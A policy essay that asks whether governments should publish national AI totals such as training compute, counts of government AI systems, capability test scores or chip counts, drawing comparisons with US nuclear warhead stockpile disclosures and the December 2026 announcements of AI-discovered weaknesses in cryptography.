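A government could publish the largest number of arithmetic operations that anyone in the country had used to train one AI model. Policymakers have often used this measure in rules for AI. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 told companies to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

The figure for the largest training run has a fairly clear unit, although someone must decide whether to count practice problems that the model solves late in training, or text that other models wrote for it to learn from. The larger difficulty is that the figure is a maximum rather than a national total, like the yield of the most powerful American warhead. It would describe one company's model, and most people in the industry could guess which one.

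Outside estimates may not be reliable either. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that people often overestimate the computing power used to train its Claude models. Most of those released in 2026 used less than 10^26 operations each, and many used far less, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. They included models that advanced the state of the art. A government that judged its country's progress by the largest training run could therefore miss some of the most capable models, because a company had found a way to build them with less computing power.

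### Counting the government's AI systems

The United States already publishes counts of this kind. A December 2020 executive order requires civilian agencies to list their uses of AI every year. The order excludes classified and sensitive uses, as well as AI in defense or national security systems, so the lists omit most of what a foreign government would want to know.

The Defense Department's count of its AI uses is public. Officials there told the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, that the department had reported 378 AI "use cases" as of February 2026. GAO's October 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence*, defines a use case as a specific situation in which people use AI. The Department of Veterans Affairs listed 367 AI systems in health care, benefits and other services, according to *VA inventory report reveals 367 AI systems operating in healthcare*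 (Oliverio, 2026).

This doesn't show that the two departments rely on AI to about the same degree. GAO's example of a use case is Maven, a military program that identifies objects in images and video and helps commanders locate them. If the department counts Maven as one use, Maven adds no more to the total than a program that sorts forms. The department could also double its total by dividing each use into two. Stewart describes an Epoch AI estimate that counts AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) instead of uses. Epoch AI estimates that the world could soon have nearly 2 billion agents if they ran on cheap models. A government could reasonably describe the same office as having one AI system or 10,000 agents.

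This figure is otherwise a good candidate for publication. A total reveals little about any one system, auditors can examine the list behind it, and no private company has to cooperate. But the government still depends on its own staff to report. The Pentagon's AI office issues guidance and leaves the military services and defense agencies to carry it out, so the total probably reflects what each of them thinks is worth reporting.

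### Scores on capability tests

Tests measure what AI can do more directly than a count of chips does. The British government publishes some test results through its AI Security Institute (AISI), which it founded in 2023. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on research into more than 30 leading systems.

AISI's newest results come from a simulated company network that AI models try to break into. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (AISI, 2026), published on December 1, reports that these two models from the American company OpenAI succeeded in every completed run, while an earlier one, GPT-5.6 Sol, never did. GPT-6.2 Astra made 12 attempts, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The testers had switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, so the results measure the models' capabilities, not what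 an ordinary customer could get them to do.

These government disclosures are not national totals. AISI, a British agency, tested American products and named them. The figures show neither how capable British AI is nor what either government can do with AI. AISI's coverage also depends on which models companies let it test, and it expects to include other developers later.

The official warhead series covers more than 60 years in the same unit, but a single AI test does not stay useful long enough for a yearly series. AISI reported in April 2026 that a model had completed its earlier and easier test network for the first time, and by December two models had beaten the much harder one. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that on another benchmark (a standard test for comparing models), AI systems went from reproducing research results about 20 percent of the time in 2024 to near-perfect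 scores 15 months later.

Epoch AI tries to solve this by combining many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. It fixes the scale by giving one 2024 model 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5, from 2025, 150. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. In mid-July 2026 the leading American model had about 162 points and the leading Chinese one about 157, with margins of error that slightly overlapped. Epoch AI has already published these scores, so a government using the index would add information only by testing models that companies have not released.

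### How far each figure drifts before publication

The warhead total for September 2023 was nearly ten months old when the government released it. That hardly mattered, because the stockpile had changed by only 20 warheads in the preceding year. AI figures change much faster. Roodman and Bye (2026) found in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games has fallen 13-fold a year.

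Over a delay of 9.7 months, the cost would fall by a factor of

13^(9.7/12) ≈ 8

so a government that took as long to publish this figure as it took with the warheads would give a cost eight times too high on the day it came out. The newest official warhead total is now more than three years old. At the same rate, an AI cost from September 2023 would be about 3,500 times too high.

The rate is an average, and some costs have fallen much faster. In January 2025 an OpenAI model could score 75 percent on a test of graduate-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, another did as well for 0.04 cents. That is a 750-fold fall, compared with about 40-fold at the average rate. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), the full report behind the estimate, also gives the average as a fall of about 47 percent every quarter. At that rate, even if a government published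 a cost every three months, each figure would be almost twice the current cost by the time the next one came out.

The next table applies the same delay to other figures. The figure for growth in spending is an estimate from Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, which also estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. The figure for cyber tasks is AISI's estimate from February 2026, reported in Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. It concerns the length of the tasks that a model can complete alone 80 percent of the time, measured by how long they would take a human expert.

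| Figure | Recent rate of change | Change over 9.7 months |
|---|---|---|
| US warhead stockpile | Down 20 in fiscal year 2023 | Down 0.4 percent |
| OpenAI's spending on computing | Up 3-fold a year | Up 2.4-fold |
| Anthropic's spending on computing | Up 4-fold a year | Up 3-fold |
| Length of cyber task a model can do | Doubles every 4.7 months | Up 4-fold |
| Cost of a given benchmark score | Down 13-fold a year | Down 8-fold |
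| Best score on Epoch's index | Up 14 points a year | Up 11 points |

Drift affects test scores most. Eleven points is about twice the gap between the leading American and Chinese models in July, so a government that published its country's best score ten months late could make the country look behind when it was ahead. The score would usually belong to a model that others had already overtaken. GPT-4 led the index for about a year after March 2023, but Epoch AI found that no model since has led for much more than three months. Models that anyone can download might also have caught up by then. In tests during 2025, AISI found that they were 6 to 10 months behind the best models at cyber tasks, and it later found a smaller gap. The speed of drift is also hard to predict, since AISI's estimate of the doubling time was 8 months as recently as November 2025.

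A figure of 10^26 operations for the largest training run would still be a correct record of what a company did, but it would become a poorer guide to how capable a model is as developers learn to get the same ability from less computing.

Chip and power totals also become less informative over time, though more slowly. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of a benchmark score has fallen six times faster than the cost of computing, so most of the fall probably came from better models rather than cheaper chips. A country with the same chips as a year ago can now do far more with them. The total would still show how many chips there are, and officials could keep it reasonably current by publishing it every quarter. Falling costs have little direct effect on a count of the government's AI systems, but that count's main weakness is the unit it uses, the AI system.

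### Most of the information belongs to companies

The Energy Department can count US warheads without getting data from companies. The US government can also count its own AI systems and the computing power it buys, but private companies own most of the chips, train the leading models and decide what to reveal about them. The government would need those companies' figures to publish national totals, because it cannot declassify numbers it does not have.

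Companies have recently published some of these figures themselves. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist released the company's record of pretraining loss. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposed the measure as a way to compare developers and set shared safety standards, but admitted that publishing it would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands.

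OpenAI published the loss of 13 models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year since then, seven times as fast. Outsiders could calculate these rates because OpenAI published a series rather than a single number. Readers of the warhead series can similarly work out how many warheads are waiting to be dismantled.

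Outsiders can't check the numbers because the code is private. Comparing companies is also difficult. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that scores depend on the sample of text and on how each model divides text into pieces. He adds that loss covers only pretraining. By this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ very little, yet Epoch's index puts them at 126 and 153. A government that had reported only its country's lowest pretraining loss would have shown almost no progress while AI improved greatly.

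Anthropic replied on December 4 with its own curve, which goes back to its first Claude model in 2023 and includes three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, called loss an excellent research tool but objected to using it as a limit. Kaplan argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. The paper's third objection is that a limit on loss would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, a later stage that loss does not cover, in which models learn to solve problems and behave as assistants. The first two objections apply fully to a figure that a government only publishes, but the third matters less.

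Both disclosures came from companies, not the government. The companies chose the measure, the sample and the date, and either could stop publishing at any time. Officials could not add the two curves together to get an American total, because losses cannot be summed the way chips or warheads can. The unreleased models also show how much a government could miss if it looked only at products already for sale.

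Officials could fill the gaps by asking companies to report voluntarily, requiring reports by law, or making access to unreleased models a condition of government contracts. If reporting were voluntary and one large company refused, the published total would be only a minimum, and readers would have to guess how much was missing.

Required reports would still need checking. Larsen and Dean want companies to log every job their chips run, sort the jobs by purpose and publish each purpose's share, with an independent auditor to verify the results, though they say they are not confident in any particular detail of the plan. METR has already done a related kind of review. Its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which relied substantially on non-public evidence. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions for the review,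 and METR tried to indicate where non-public evidence had influenced its conclusions, but readers could not examine that evidence themselves. A national total built from audited reports would have the same limitation, because the public and foreign governments would see only the sum, while the government and the auditor could check the figures that went into it.

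## Whether publishing AI totals would reassure rivals or speed them up

A confidence-building measure is a step that lowers the risk of conflict through openness or cooperation, without limiting anyone's weapons. Publishing the stockpile total fits that description. Researchers have also discussed such measures for AI. Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre wrote a report on them in January 2021 for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Shoker and colleagues published the proceedings of a workshop on them in August 2023. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on controls built into AI hardware, cites both.

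Mauricio Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) looked for lessons in how states check each other's nuclear weapons. Baker expected AI to raise similar problems, such as protecting secrets during inspections and counting items with both civilian and military uses across a whole country. But states would probably accept only less burdensome checks on AI, because most of them gave AI security a low priority in 2023. A voluntary total might suit these governments, since it needs no inspectors.

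More recent work also puts openness before limits. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) suggests that it may be too early for AI arms control, because countries are still working out what they want from AI, and offers confidence-building measures as another tool. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sketches a hypothetical path for the United States and China that starts with transparency and a joint declaration that neither will be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical systems such as power grids and hospitals. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) favors early agreements against secrecy, because countries may otherwise suspect each other of running hidden AI projects. In *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince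 rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival.

None of these works appears to propose the US stockpile total as a model for AI. Applying the nuclear experience to AI totals is therefore an inference that has to allow for large differences between warheads and chips.

### Reasons to publish before there is a treaty

A rival's published total could stop a government from preparing for something much worse than the truth. Suppose a government thinks a rival's military and intelligence agencies have between 30,000 and 300,000 advanced chips. A cautious planner will prepare for 300,000. If the rival then publishes a total of 120,000 and the planner believes it, the worst case falls by 60 percent.

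This reassurance would not last long. If the agencies could quadruple their capacity in a year, as Epoch AI estimates Anthropic has done with its spending on computing, the planner would have to allow for 300,000 chips again after about eight months. Without the release, the planner would be allowing for 750,000 by then. The warhead total stays useful for much longer because, even at its fastest yearly change between 2017 and 2023, it would take more than three years to grow by 5 percent. A government that wanted to calm its rivals with an AI total would have to keep publishing it, probably several times a year.

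A published AI total might also have to include private companies. Patell and Guest cite research which found that Chinese military researchers treated the abilities of Google DeepMind, a private AI laboratory, as an extension of American state power. Officials in Beijing who think this way would add the companies' chips to whatever Washington declared for its own agencies, so a low figure for the agencies alone would do little to reassure them.

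The second reason to publish is to make disclosure a habit before states negotiate a treaty. The United States had nuclear weapons for 65 years before it published a current stockpile total, and by then secrecy was long-standing policy in Moscow and Beijing. Governments have had much less time to settle on a policy for AI totals. The first government to publish would also choose a unit that others could copy. If Washington counted chips and Beijing counted megawatts, nobody could compare the two totals, a problem that already exists with the national reports under the NPT.

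A first release might not lead other countries to publish, since only Britain took a similar step after the American disclosure in 2010. The same could happen with AI totals, especially if the first country to publish is the one others are trying to catch up with.

The argument that publishing totals would inform the public doesn't depend on how other countries respond. Americans can read lists of how civilian agencies use AI, but the lists leave out classified uses. Publishing the total computing capacity of the defense and intelligence agencies would let voters and most members of Congress notice if it doubled and ask why, without revealing what any agency used it for.

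Patell and Guest want more congressional oversight of weapons developed with AI, partly because it might reassure rivals. The Pentagon runs its most sensitive weapons projects as "special access programs", and the defense secretary can restrict reporting on some of them to a few leaders and senior staff of the congressional defense and intelligence committees. Patell and Guest suggest ending that option for weapons developed with AI, so that more people in Washington would know about such a weapon and could object to its use. A published total would do little to support this oversight, since it would show that capacity had grown but not that anyone had built a weapon.

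### What a rival might do with the figure

Publishing an AI total could calm rivals whose fears are exaggerated, but it could also confirm fears that are justified. According to Patell and Guest, rivals may doubt that AI can give any country a decisive advantage, that the United States is on its way to getting one, or that it would use such an advantage to threaten their survival. While these doubts last, the United States has less need to reassure them. A large American total would make it harder to doubt that the United States is on its way to a decisive advantage, but it would not show how the United States would use one. Patell and Guest warn that, at worst, a country that fears for its survival might attack before the United States gains the advantage. They also warn that frightened governments might develop and deploy AI more recklessly to keep up, a less drastic danger.

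A published total would not by itself determine how either country responded. Suppose China believes that the United States has three times as many AI chips as it does, and the official American figure shows that it has five times as many. Chinese officials could respond by buying more chips, by getting more out of the ones they have, or by seeking an agreement while they still have something to offer. If the figure instead showed that the United States had only one and a half times as many, they might relax, or they might decide that a little more effort would put them ahead. American politicians could use the same small lead to demand more spending.

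News of American AI capabilities may have made Chinese officials both more suspicious of the United States and more cautious about AI. In a September 2026 article, Chen Yixin, who heads China's Ministry of State Security, named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (Martin, 2026) reported that Chen was worried about what the models could do but did not accuse anyone of using them against China. The day after Chen's article appeared, China's internet regulator published new guidance that lists "loss of control" of AI among the core risks. Gulf News' *AI 'warning shots' focus Beijing on national security risks* reported that month that the hacking ability of the best models was changing how Beijing saw the dangers. Neither report shows that China sped up or slowed down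 its own AI work in response.

Patell and Guest see a similar risk in their own proposals. If the Pentagon tightened its special access rules for secret AI weapons or revised its directive on autonomous ones, rivals might conclude that it had learned of some new capability and hurry to match it. They think the benefits of changing the special access rules probably outweigh this risk, because the change would be fairly weak evidence that the United States was close to a decisive advantage. That reasoning applies less well to a national chip total, because rivals would learn much more about American capacity from it than from a change in procedure.

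Rivals would also have trouble checking the total. To be fully reassured, they would have to believe that the United States had no powerful AI systems they did not know about. Patell and Guest think verifying this might require tracking large amounts of computing power inside the country, to rule out secret data centers. A published total could help because outside researchers could compare it with their own estimates. If they found many more chips than the government had declared, they would know something was wrong. If they found fewer, they might have missed some, or the government might have exaggerated.

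The benefits of publishing a total would be mainly diplomatic, but much of the harm would fall on companies, because a total can reveal what each company owns if there are only a few. A foreign government could also work out these holdings if some of the companies had published their own figures.

### A total that keeps rising

When the United States disclosed its stockpile in 2010, its 5,113 warheads were 84 percent fewer than at the 1967 peak, so American diplomats could present the number as proof of disarmament. Most AI figures are rising, some of them several-fold a year, and governments would struggle to present them as evidence of restraint.

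The nuclear record suggests that governments become less open when their totals are about to rise, as Britain did in 2021 and France in 2026. Governments may behave differently with AI, because they like to boast about it. On December 2, 2026, the NSA, the US agency that breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, issued a statement with two other government bodies about weaknesses that AI had found in encryption. It opens by celebrating American technological leadership and commits the Trump administration to maintaining it in "Super Intelligence", the administration's term for advanced AI. A rising AI total would support that message, so officials might be happy to publish it, but it would alarm a rival worried about American dominance.

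A rising total can still reassure a rival that expected a larger rise. If Chinese officials thought American computing capacity had quadrupled and an official figure showed that it had only doubled, they might feel safer. But they would not know why it had grown less than they expected. The United States might have chosen to hold back, run short of electricity, or received its chips late. Its developers might also have needed fewer new chips because they had found ways to get more from the old ones, which would not reassure China.

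Even a falling total could mislead. A country that replaced 10 million old chips with 5 million new ones, each three times as powerful, would report half as many chips but have 50 percent more computing capacity. Reporting total computing capacity instead would fix this, but that figure would rise.

Restraint also depends partly on intentions, which rivals cannot learn from a count of equipment. Patell and Guest explain why even gestures that require large sacrifices may fail to reveal them. A country that planned to dominate others with AI would gain more from appearing peaceful in the meantime than a country with no such plan, so it would make any sacrifice that a peaceful country would. A government's aims can also change once it has overwhelming power, or when new people take office, and an honest total for this year would not help rivals predict such a change.

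### AI figures that could show restraint

A government could publish the share of its country's computing that goes into making AI more capable, instead of the total. Larsen and Dean want companies to report similar shares. A share is easy to misread because it can fall while total computing grows. If a country's capacity grew from 10 million chips to 40 million and the share fell from 60 percent to 30 percent, the number of chips used to make AI more capable would still double, from 6 million to 12 million.

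Another option is a ceiling, like the one Britain publishes for its warheads. A government could announce that its defense agencies would not use more than a certain amount of computing power before a certain date. This would show restraint if the ceiling were well below what the agencies could afford. But computing needs are hard to predict, so the government would be tempted to set the ceiling too high to matter or to raise it later, as Britain did.

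Some published figures could stay at zero. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* notes that the United States and China agreed in 2024 to restrict AI's control over nuclear weapons. Each country could declare every year that it had zero AI systems with authority to launch a nuclear weapon. The number would not go out of date as technology improved, and it would not reveal which country was ahead. But rivals could not check it, because proving that something does not exist is harder than proving that it does. The declaration would amount to a promise repeated every year, and a government that stopped making it would attract attention.

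The most persuasive figure might be the number of American chips that another country could seize. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could keep many of its AI chips somewhere it has little control, and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise of restraint, the host country could confiscate or destroy them. Patell and Guest do not propose publishing a yearly count, but one would be easy to produce, and the host could check it by counting the chips in its own buildings.

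They present this idea as speculative and think it very unlikely that Washington would agree to anything like it today. A country with powerful enough AI might also take its chips back by force. The number of chips held abroad would also have to grow with the national total. One million chips would be 10 percent of a national total of 10 million but only 2.5 percent of 40 million, and a government might accept losing that share to gain a decisive advantage.

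### The cryptography disclosures of December 2026

In the first week of December 2026, US officials and two AI companies revealed that a dangerous new capability existed but kept the details secret.

The joint government statement of December 2 disclosed that American AI companies had reported discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". It did not name the companies or algorithms, and it identified no "immediate and widespread threat". The next day Ollie Whitehouse, the chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told reporters that the discovery was new and valid. Whitehouse said the center had learned of it from the United States through classified channels (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He would not identify the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers.

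The companies identified themselves on December 5. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) wrote that researchers testing unreleased models at the two companies had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect the new American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand future quantum computers. The companies withheld their methods, the names of the algorithms and the exact dates of the discoveries. They had consulted the government closely on "what to disclose and when".

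Few people outside the companies and the two governments could check any of this. Britain's confirmation is some evidence, because its experts had access to classified information and staked their reputation on the finding. But Britain is a close American ally and had heard about the discovery from Washington, so a suspicious Chinese official would not treat its confirmation as independent. Whitehouse also did not explain how the center had validated the discovery. In his critique *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, the independent cybersecurity expert Soghoian (2026) reports that academic cryptographers have mostly kept quiet and that, as he understands it, those who know the details have promised secrecy.

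Outsiders soon started guessing which algorithms were weak. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA had published guidance telling operators of the most sensitive government networks to remove several encryption methods, some of which also protect ordinary websites. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from that guidance that the secret might be an attack on a common type of encryption called 256-bit elliptic curves. The security writer Bruce Schneier said he had heard much the same from a reliable source. These guesses may be wrong, but a separate official document had again given outsiders a basis for guessing at a secret, as happened with the number of retired warheads in 2009.

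The lack of detail also caused alarm. On the day of the joint statement, the NSA separately called the discoveries a "significant threat" (*US agency says recent discoveries by AI firms pose 'significant threat'*, The Korea Herald, 2026). The two descriptions can both be true, since a threat can be significant without being immediate, but readers had no facts with which to reconcile them. The price of bitcoin, which depends on cryptography, plunged. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) quotes a US official assuring people that they did not have to hoard food. Soghoian worries that panic will lead organizations to replace their encryption too quickly and break important systems. The announcement of 5,113 warheads carried much less risk of such a reaction, because a number is harder to misread than a word like "significant" and nobody had to act on it.

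Whether the disclosures helped rivals is harder to judge. Someone who learns that a weakness exists has more reason to look for it. But researchers were already using Chinese models for related work. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) describes a report by researchers at Finnish and Chinese universities, who credited such models with helping to find 63 flaws in technologies meant to protect information against future computers. The report came out on November 30, two days before the American announcement, so the announcement cannot have prompted it. Citing the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, Anthropic and OpenAI also argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

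The US government seems to have been more worried about the research than about the announcement. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had paused their AI-powered cryptography research at the NSA's request, according to a Reuters report carried in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026). The agency was also considering a rule that would let it see important findings first. One of Reuters' sources said the pause had set Anthropic back nearly two months, and that by some estimates Chinese models were only 90 days behind. If both figures are right and Chinese researchers kept working, the pause could have used up almost two-thirds of the American lead in this field. A national total of chips or data-center power would not have shown the pause, because the companies could use the same machines for something else.

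The table sets these disclosures beside a yearly AI total of the kind a government might publish.

| | Cryptographic weaknesses, December 2026 | A yearly national AI total |
|---|---|---|
| Who has the information | Two companies, and the governments that learned of the findings | A government, relying largely on company reports |
| What the public learns | That weaknesses exist | How much a country has |
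| What stays secret | Algorithms, methods and dates of discovery | Owners, locations and uses |
| Who can check it | The companies and a few officials | Outside researchers, roughly |
| What readers can do with it | Replace old encryption sooner | Compare it with earlier years and other countries |

The companies could eventually prove what they found, because any competent mathematician will be able to check their methods once they release them. They might be able to prove it sooner, without explaining how the attack works, by decrypting a message that a doubter supplied. But this would reveal which algorithm was weak, and it would not work if the attack is still too slow to use in practice. Even if a government published every detail of its chip inventory, it could not prove its total without letting someone into its data centers to check that the list was complete.

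The disclosure also had an immediate practical purpose. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to replace their own encryption earlier, in the first half of 2027, and Google and Mozilla have also sped up their plans. Once everyone has replaced the weak algorithms, the secret will be worth little and the companies will have less reason to keep it. A yearly total has no such end point. Most of its value would come from later releases, which would show how quickly a country's capacity was growing, and a government could stop publishing them at any time.
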